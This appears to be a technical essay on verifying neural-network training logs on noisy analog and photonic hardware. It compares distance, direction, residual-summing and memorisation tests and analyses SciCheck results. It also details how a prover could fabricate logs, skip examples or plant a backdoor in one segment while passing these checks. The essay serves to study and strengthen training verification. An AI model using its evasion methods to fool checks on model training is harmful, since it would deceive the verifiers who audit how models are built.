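| False-alarm rate | Alarm threshold | Chance of missing an 8-kilogram loss |
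|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.6 kg | 36% |
| 1% | 9.3 kg | 63% |
| 0.1% | 12.4 kg | 86% |

The trade between missed cheating and false accusations is much harsher for a nuclear balance than for a training proof with a known noise level, because a nuclear balance is a single number and its error can't average out. A training proof becomes more like a nuclear balance when the verifier is unsure of the noise level, because that uncertainty affects all the weights at once and doesn't average out across them.

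Nuclear accountants also have this second problem. The IAEA glossary notes that evaluators traditionally treat their estimate of σ as the true value. Bonner and colleagues simulated the effect of uncertainty in the error estimates, using 30% for random errors and 50% for systematic ones. For a loss spread over four months, the detection rate of a test that simply summed the monthly balances could range from 11% to 92%. Three tests using a running total that never fell below zero were much less affected by the uncertainty and detected the loss at least 96% of the time.

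Critics have long argued that the remaining uncertainty is too large. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) puts the unexplained differences at plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel at 0.5% to 1% of the plutonium processed. For a pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of fuel a year, that is 4 to 8 kilograms of plutonium a year. Cochran estimates that a state with a large commercial plant could divert enough plutonium for a bomb in about a month without detection.

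The agency uses seals and cameras as well as accounting, and it treats a significant difference between an operator's measurement and an inspector's as a reason to investigate, not as proof of diversion. Plants can also balance their material accounts more often, so that less material passes through between measurements. Bonner and colleagues say this makes a sudden theft very likely to be detected. More frequent balancing helps less against a slow theft, and for some patterns of gradual loss, a single yearly balance detects more than twelve monthly ones.

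## Can a better test tell fabrication from noise?

A better test can often tell fabrication from noise. A plain distance test accepts a log with no training in it once the hardware noise is as large as the update. A test of whether the logged and re-executed updates point in the same direction could reject that log even if the noise were ten times as large as the update, at least for a network with 270,000 weights. But it would still accept a log in which the prover added a hidden change to real training updates or trained on only part of each batch. Catching those logs requires tests that add up small discrepancies over many steps or look for traces of the training data in the model. Random checks help against partly fabricated logs, but only if the fabricated stretches would fail the test when checked.

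Nobody appears to have tried these tests on analog or photonic hardware. The calculations below are original unless a source is cited. They again set the length of the true update to 1 and assume that noise is independent from run to run and spread evenly over the weights.

### Scaling the tolerance to the update

Fang and colleagues replace the fixed tolerance with one that depends on the update under test:

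δ = α · (length of the logged or the re-executed update, whichever is shorter)

The verifier chooses α. Setting α = 1, which keeps the angle between the two updates below 60 degrees, stopped both earlier forgeries.

Honest provers who train with a low learning rate also record small updates, so a scaled tolerance might have rejected them too. Fang and colleagues trained a model at a hundredth of the usual learning rate, and it passed in all five runs. On a GPU, rounding errors in the gradient shrink with the learning rate, so they stay small relative to the update. On some analog hardware, where a memory array forms its own updates, the same cut in learning rate would make part of the noise ratio ten times as large.

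With α = 1, the rule rejects honest provers once r reaches 1, as calculated earlier. At r = 0.9, the honest gap is 1.27 and the updates are 1.35 long, so an honest prover passes. At r = 1.1, the gap is 1.56 and the updates are 1.49 long, so an honest prover fails.

The verifier could raise α, since honest provers pass as long as

r < α / √(2 − α²)

This allows r up to 2.3 with α = 1.3 and up to 7 with α = 1.4. At α = √2, or about 1.414, honest provers pass however noisy their hardware is. But so does anyone who logs random numbers of the right overall length, because two unrelated updates of equal length are √2 times that length apart.

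*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) instead divides the gap by the average length of the two updates, and Nguyen and colleagues divide it by the length of the re-executed update. The choice makes no difference for honest provers with the same noise as the verifier, but it matters a lot for an unchanged checkpoint.

| Gap divided by | Honest, r = 0.3 | Honest, r = 1 | Honest, r = 5 | Unchanged checkpoint | Random update of the right length |
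|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter update | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.39 | no upper limit | 1.41 |
| Average of the two | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.39 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| Re-executed update | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.39 | 1.00 | 1.41 |

When the re-executed update is the yardstick, an unchanged checkpoint scores better than honest training once r exceeds 1. The other two yardsticks always detect the unchanged checkpoint, but at r = 5 none of the three separates an honest update from a random one by much.

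On quiet hardware, α = 1 is far too loose. Honest runs on a photonic multiplier with r = 0.5% differ by 0.7% of the update, but the rule allows a gap of 100%. A prover whose declared batch size equals the gradient noise scale could skip half of every batch and pass, because the resulting error is only 71%. The verifier therefore still has to measure the noise and set α to match.

### Comparing directions

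Fang and colleagues give a reason for checking direction as well as distance. If noise often reversed updates, the loss would rise and training would fail. Training succeeds despite the noise, so honest updates must tend to point in particular directions, and a plain distance test doesn't use this information.

One way to use it is to multiply the two updates together weight by weight and add up the results. A weight that moved the same way in both runs adds to the total, and a weight that moved in opposite directions subtracts from it. If the logged update is u + n and the re-executed one is u + n′, the total is

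score = u·u + u·n′ + n·u + n·n′

The first term is 1, the squared length of the true update. The other three are random and average zero. In a network with N weights, their combined standard deviation is √(2r² + r⁴) / √N.

For ResNet-20, which has 270,000 weights, √N is about 520. At r = 1, the standard deviation is √3 / 520 ≈ 0.0033. An honest update scores about 1 and an unrelated one about 0, a gap of about 300 standard deviations. At r = 10, the standard deviation is 0.19, and the gap is still about 5 standard deviations. The next table compares this with the distance test.

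| Noise ratio r | Honest gap | Gap for an unchanged checkpoint | Honest score, in standard deviations above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (lithium memory, one pulse) | 0.42 | 1.04 | 1,200 |
| 0.6 (phase-change memory) | 0.85 | 1.17 | 560 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 300 |
| 2 (metal-oxide memory) | 2.83 | 2.24 | 106 |
| 5 (hafnium-oxide memory, first fit) | 7.07 | 5.10 | 20 |
| 10 | 14.1 | 10.05 | 5 |

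From r = 1 upwards, an unchanged checkpoint is at least as close to the re-executed result as an honest one, so no distance threshold can accept the honest log and reject the other. The data still contain enough information to tell them apart. At r = 10, two honest updates are 89.4 degrees apart, while unrelated updates in a network this large are rarely more than a few tenths of a degree away from 90. The 0.6-degree difference is therefore good evidence of training.

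With the threshold halfway between 0 and 1, a single check at r = 10 would still reject about 0.5% of honest updates and accept about 0.5% of unrelated ones. Averaging the scores from 100 stretches would put honest runs about 50 standard deviations above zero. Averaging is less useful when only a few stretches in a log are fabricated. If 1% are fabricated, the average falls from 1 to 0.99, and the verifier would need about 10,000 stretches to detect the drop reliably.

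Larger networks are easier to check. With a billion weights, the honest score at r = 10 would be about 310 standard deviations above zero. With the 1,796 adjustable values of the simulated photonic design, it would be 24 standard deviations above zero at r = 1 and less than 0.5 at r = 10. Uneven updates make checking harder, as small networks do. If only 1% of ResNet-20's weights carried both the update and the noise, its honest score at r = 10 would drop from 5 standard deviations above zero to 0.5.

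### Logs that point the right way

A high score shows that the log contains the true update, but the log may contain other things too. If a prover adds a push at right angles to the true update, the score stays the same and only the length of the residual changes. The verifier therefore still needs the distance test, which allows a push as long as the noise.

The score also doesn't detect skipped examples. If a prover processes only a random part of the declared batch, the resulting gradient equals the full batch's gradient on average, with extra sampling error. That error lengthens the residual but doesn't lower the average score, so the limits on skipping are the same as under a distance test. At r = 10, a prover who declared a batch size equal to the noise scale could calculate its updates digitally from one example in 200 and pass both tests, even with no safety margin.

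A thief could combine these tricks. At r = 1, with a declared batch ten times the noise scale, processing a tenth of the examples causes an error of about 0.9. That leaves room for a pull of about 0.4 towards the stolen weights at every step. It is unclear whether the pull would overcome the genuine training, but the thief would do only about a tenth of the work.

Some hardware errors follow the gradient, which makes the score harder to interpret. If pulses move the prover's devices only 70% as far as the verifier's, an honest prover's log scores 0.7. A verifier who accepts that score also accepts logs from provers who left out 30% of each update.

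Errors that repeat on the same chip can raise the score even if the prover did no training. Suppose unequal responses to up and down pulses cause a drift half as long as the true update. A prover who logs only the drift would score 0.25, because the re-executed update contains the same drift. At r = 1 that is about 75 standard deviations above zero, so a score well above chance doesn't prove training, and the verifier has to require one near 1. Running the same pulses with the training signal removed would measure the drift, which the verifier could then subtract from both the logged and the re-executed update.

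The direction test is nearly useless for chips that train by random nudges, because every honest update lies along the logged pattern of nudges, forwards or backwards. A forger can follow the same pattern and guess the sign correctly half the time. The verifier has to compare the measured differences over many steps instead.

### Comparing gradients weight by weight

A single distance can hide a change concentrated in a few weights. Su and colleagues avoid this by comparing whole distributions. The verifier re-executes a stretch of training, then calculates the gradient at the logged weights and at the re-executed weights, using the same batch. It sorts the differences between the two gradients by size and checks them against limits from the 1st to the 100th percentile. Su and colleagues set these limits at three times the honest differences they measured across ten types of GPU.

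The test caught every shortcut they tried, including dropping one tenth of a batch, reusing an old gradient, cutting the precision to 16 bits and altering the input data. Even without the factor of 3, the limits rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps. With it, the highest false-rejection rate was 1.1%, which occurred when they set the limits on one dataset and used them on another.

The margins give a rough idea of how the test would cope with noisier hardware. On average, the least conspicuous shortcut produced differences about 700 times the limits, and the most conspicuous about 2 million times. Analog hardware may need tolerances several hundred to several hundred thousand times wider than a GPU's. At the lower end of that range the test might still catch most of these shortcuts, but at the upper end many would fit inside the limits. (A log fails if it exceeds the limit at any percentile,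 so the average margin may understate what the test can catch.)

### Averaging repeated re-executions

The verifier can reduce its own noise by re-executing the same stretch K times and averaging the results. The typical honest gap then falls from √2 · r to

r · √(1 + 1/K)

Ten repeats bring it to 1.05r, but more repeats can't bring it below r, because the log contains the noise from the prover's one original run.

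Averaging helps the direction test more. At r = 10, the honest score is 5 standard deviations above zero with one re-execution, 16 with ten and 37 with 100. The limit is 52. The compute required rises in proportion to the number of repeats, so the verifier would probably save this for stretches that look suspicious.

When a stretch fails, Choi and colleagues similarly suggest re-executing it several more times to see whether the logged weights are a clear outlier among the results. On noisy hardware, a log can also be suspiciously close to the average of those results. This can happen if the prover declared an analog chip but calculated the update digitally, so the log lacks the chip's noise. Checking for this would catch a careless prover, but a careful one could replace the missing noise with random numbers or a deliberate error.

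Repeating a calculation doesn't reveal errors that are the same every time. Alpay and Başaran introduced such an error into a GPU calculation. The difference between runs stayed at zero, while a separate mathematical check showed the error rising from 0.002 to 0.22. A verifier who averages repeated runs on one chip should therefore also compare the result with one from another chip or a digital calculation.

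### Adding up the residuals

A steady push that is too small to detect in any one update still accumulates faster than noise, so the verifier can look for it by summing the residuals from many steps.

Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use this idea to protect training spread over many machines, some of which may send false gradients. A central computer keeps a running sum of each machine's gradients and permanently removes any machine whose sum differs too much from a typical one. The permitted difference grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. They prove that, with suitable settings, the method almost certainly keeps every honest machine and that any dishonest machines it misses do little harm.

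The proof assumes that more than half the machines are honest and that honest noise never, or only very rarely, exceeds a fixed bound. A verifier usually has only one log, so its own re-executions would have to replace the honest majority. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) also argues that a defence must use information from multiple rounds to stop an attacker who coordinates small changes across them.

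The verifier could divide the training steps it re-executes into two random halves, add up the residuals in each half, multiply the two sums weight by weight, and add the products. Independent noise gives a total near zero, while a steady push by the prover in one direction gives a positive total. The verifier doesn't need to know the noise level in advance. For a network with 270,000 weights and a push a hundredth as long as the noise at each step, the total would be 5 standard deviations above zero after about 400 steps. If the prover made the push at only a tenth of the steps, reaching the same level would take about 40,000 steps.

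A forger could vary the direction of the pushes so that they cancel out, but the pushes would then move the model much less. Honest hardware poses a greater difficulty because it can also produce a steady residual. If the verifier's chip responds to pulses slightly differently from the prover's, the differences add up just as deliberate pushes do. Re-executing on the prover's own chip would remove most of these differences, provided the chip hasn't drifted.

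### Looking for traces of the training data

Choi and colleagues also describe a test that doesn't depend on repeating the update. Their goal is to verify which data a model was trained on, and they use the fact that a model does unusually well on examples it has just seen. They define memorisation as

memorisation = average loss on unseen examples − loss on the training example

They trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. On average, memorisation of the data from each 1,000-step stretch peaked at the checkpoint right after it. When they replaced later checkpoints with points on a straight line to the final weights, the peaks disappeared. The test needs only about 1% of the data, so the verifier can apply it to every checkpoint. The test and a check on the order of the data together take about 1.3% as much compute as training.

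A variation of this test estimates what fraction of the declared examples the prover skipped. It sets a threshold at the level of improvement that 10% of unseen examples fall below during a stretch of training. If the prover skipped all the declared data, about 10% of that data should fall below the threshold too. If only 5% does, then at most about half was skipped. On GPT-2, this method separated honest stretches from ones with 5%, 50% or 95% of the data missing.

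A memorisation test could fill a gap left by the direction test, which gives the same average score to an honest log and to one based on half of each batch. Hardware noise would matter only if it hid what the model had learned, and the verifier could measure the losses on a digital computer. But memorisation weakened near the end of training, when the learning rate was low, although it was stronger in larger models. The test also can't detect undeclared extra data, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to try.

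A memorisation test does little to stop deliberate steering. When Su and colleagues used one to limit an attacker tampering with Qwen3-4B, the attacker changed 86% of the targeted answers, the same share as with no test.

### Fixing the choices before training

Most forgeries depend on the prover choosing something after the fact, such as convenient starting weights, altered data or a tiny learning rate. Choi and colleagues take away the first two choices. The prover computes a fingerprint of the whole dataset, adds a 32-bit number of its own and computes a second fingerprint, which becomes the random seed. This seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the data changes the seed, so a forger can't design a batch for a particular point in training without changing when it is used.

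The prover can get about 4 billion different seeds by changing the number it chooses. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is too few to find a starting point from which training leads to a given set of stolen weights, because large networks can end training with so many different weights. The argument fails for simple linear models, which end with nearly the same weights wherever they start.

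Their protocol doesn't fix the learning rate, and they name false learning rates as an attack that needs more research. Su and colleagues close this gap by publishing the training settings before the run, and so do Nguyen and colleagues. In Su and colleagues' system, the prover must also commit to one chain of checkpoints, in which each stretch of training starts exactly where the previous one ended and the last checkpoint is the delivered model. Nguyen and colleagues note that their own protocol lacks this rule, so a prover could log one run and submit the model from another.

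These measures stop the near-zero-update attack, but a prover can still log an unchanged checkpoint if the hardware is noisy enough to hide the missing update.

Noise also lets the prover choose among results, which no advance commitment can prevent. The prover can run the same step 100 times and keep the result closest to its target. With 270,000 weights, this moves each step toward the target by about 0.5% of the size of the noise. Every logged result is genuine, so no test of a single step could detect the selection, and the two-halves test would need about 1,700 steps. Training this way takes 100 times as much compute, so it would be pointless for a thief, though it might be worthwhile for a state.

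### SciCheck's two layers

Nguyen and colleagues' SciCheck system combines several of these ideas. The scientist can experiment privately before publishing the settings for the run they will submit. A second scientist, the verifier, trains a reference model with the same settings. The first layer of checks compares statistics from the two runs, and the second re-executes parts of the submitted run.

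For the first layer, the prover records at least 14 statistics for every batch, such as the loss and the length of the gradient. A neural network trained on the verifier's records looks for unusual patterns. A simpler check uses what Nguyen and colleagues call the effective signal:

effective signal = (mean gradient)² / ((mean gradient)² + variance of the gradient)

The mean and variance are over all the weights. If a cheat reverses the sign of a random fraction s of the gradient's entries, the effective signal falls to about (1 − 2s)² of its honest value. Reversing 10% leaves 64%, and reversing 30% leaves 16%. The check rejects runs that average less than 40% of the verifier's value.

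Hardware noise would have the same effect on an honest prover. Independent noise in the gradient reduces the effective signal to about 1 / (1 + r²), which falls below 40% when r exceeds about 1.2. The verifier's reference run would therefore have to use equally noisy hardware.

In the second layer, the verifier re-executes ten random 50-step segments from the committed checkpoints. The tolerance is ten times the largest error in the verifier's own honest segments.

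Of the three test networks, one classified particle-physics data, one told cats from dogs, and one compressed and reconstructed handwritten digits. The cheats either reversed gradient signs, corrupted the training data, or stopped training early and fabricated the rest of the log.

| | Physics data | Cats and dogs | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest runs rejected | 0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Reversed signs missed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
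| Corrupted data missed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Logs with 10% fabricated missed | 38% | 47% | 31% |
| Logs with 30% fabricated missed | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Logs with 50% fabricated missed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Re-execution alone matched the full system on two of the networks and did slightly better than it on cats and dogs, where the statistical layer only added false rejections.

The forgers got past the statistical layer by copying the statistics from their last real epoch and adding a little random variation. Nguyen and colleagues tried three detectors, and each rated a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A check for exact repeats never went off because of the added variation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest recalculating the statistics during re-execution and comparing them with the submitted ones.

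Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, mostly because of the reference run. Re-executing the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds.

### Choosing what to check afterwards

If a fraction s of a log is fabricated, k random checks catch it at least 1 − (1 − s)^k of the time. For ten checks and 10% fabrication, this gives 65%, so up to 35% of forgers should go undetected. The measured rates of 31% to 47% are roughly in line with that. Raising the detection rate to 95% would take 29 checks. The ten checks would have caught a prover who tampered with just one segment, perhaps to plant a backdoor, only 1.5% to 12% of the time.

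The prover mustn't know the selection in advance. Alpay and Başaran tested a related check that multiplies a claimed result by random numbers. An attacker who knew the numbers beforehand could pass with a result that was wrong by half its size. Deriving the numbers from the claimed result stopped this. Jin and colleagues warn that a verifier who begins checking before training ends may reveal its checking habits. SciCheck has a similar problem if it reveals its selection one epoch at a time, because once it has revealed all ten segments, the prover can safely fabricate the rest. Deciding independently for each segment whether to check it would avoid this.

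The formula also assumes that every fabricated segment fails. If one passes with probability q, the chance of catching the log becomes

1 − (1 − s · (1 − q))^k

The next table shows the result when a fifth of the segments are fabricated.

| Chance that a fabricated segment passes | Logs caught with 10 checks | Logs caught with 100 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89% | more than 99.9% |
| 50% | 65% | more than 99.9% |
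| 90% | 18% | 87% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

More checks can make up for a test that misses most fabricated segments, but not for one that misses them all. In a large network with a known noise level, the middle rows would be unusual, because the length of the noise varies so little between runs that a given forgery will nearly always pass or nearly always fail. A forger who knows the tolerance can make sure that it passes.

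In one SciCheck run, for example, the verifier happened to select the segment of a fabricated cats-and-dogs log in which real training had stopped. The prover had computed 35 of the segment's 50 steps, which left an error of 0.58. This was within the tolerance of 0.65, so the segment passed. Another verifier's tolerance was as high as 0.84. If the error grows with the square root of the number of missing steps, a prover could skip about 30 of the 50 steps in a segment and stay within that tolerance. Doing this in every segment would save more than half the work, and re-executing the whole log wouldn't expose it.

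Fines can't compensate for a test that fails to separate fabrication from noise. Su and colleagues require the provider to pay a deposit, which it loses if a check fails. In their example, checking 1% of stretches instead of 5% raised the necessary deposit from about $490 to about $2,440. Their formula works only if a dishonest provider is more likely to fail than an honest one. If noise makes the two equally likely to fail, no deposit can make honesty more profitable than cheating.
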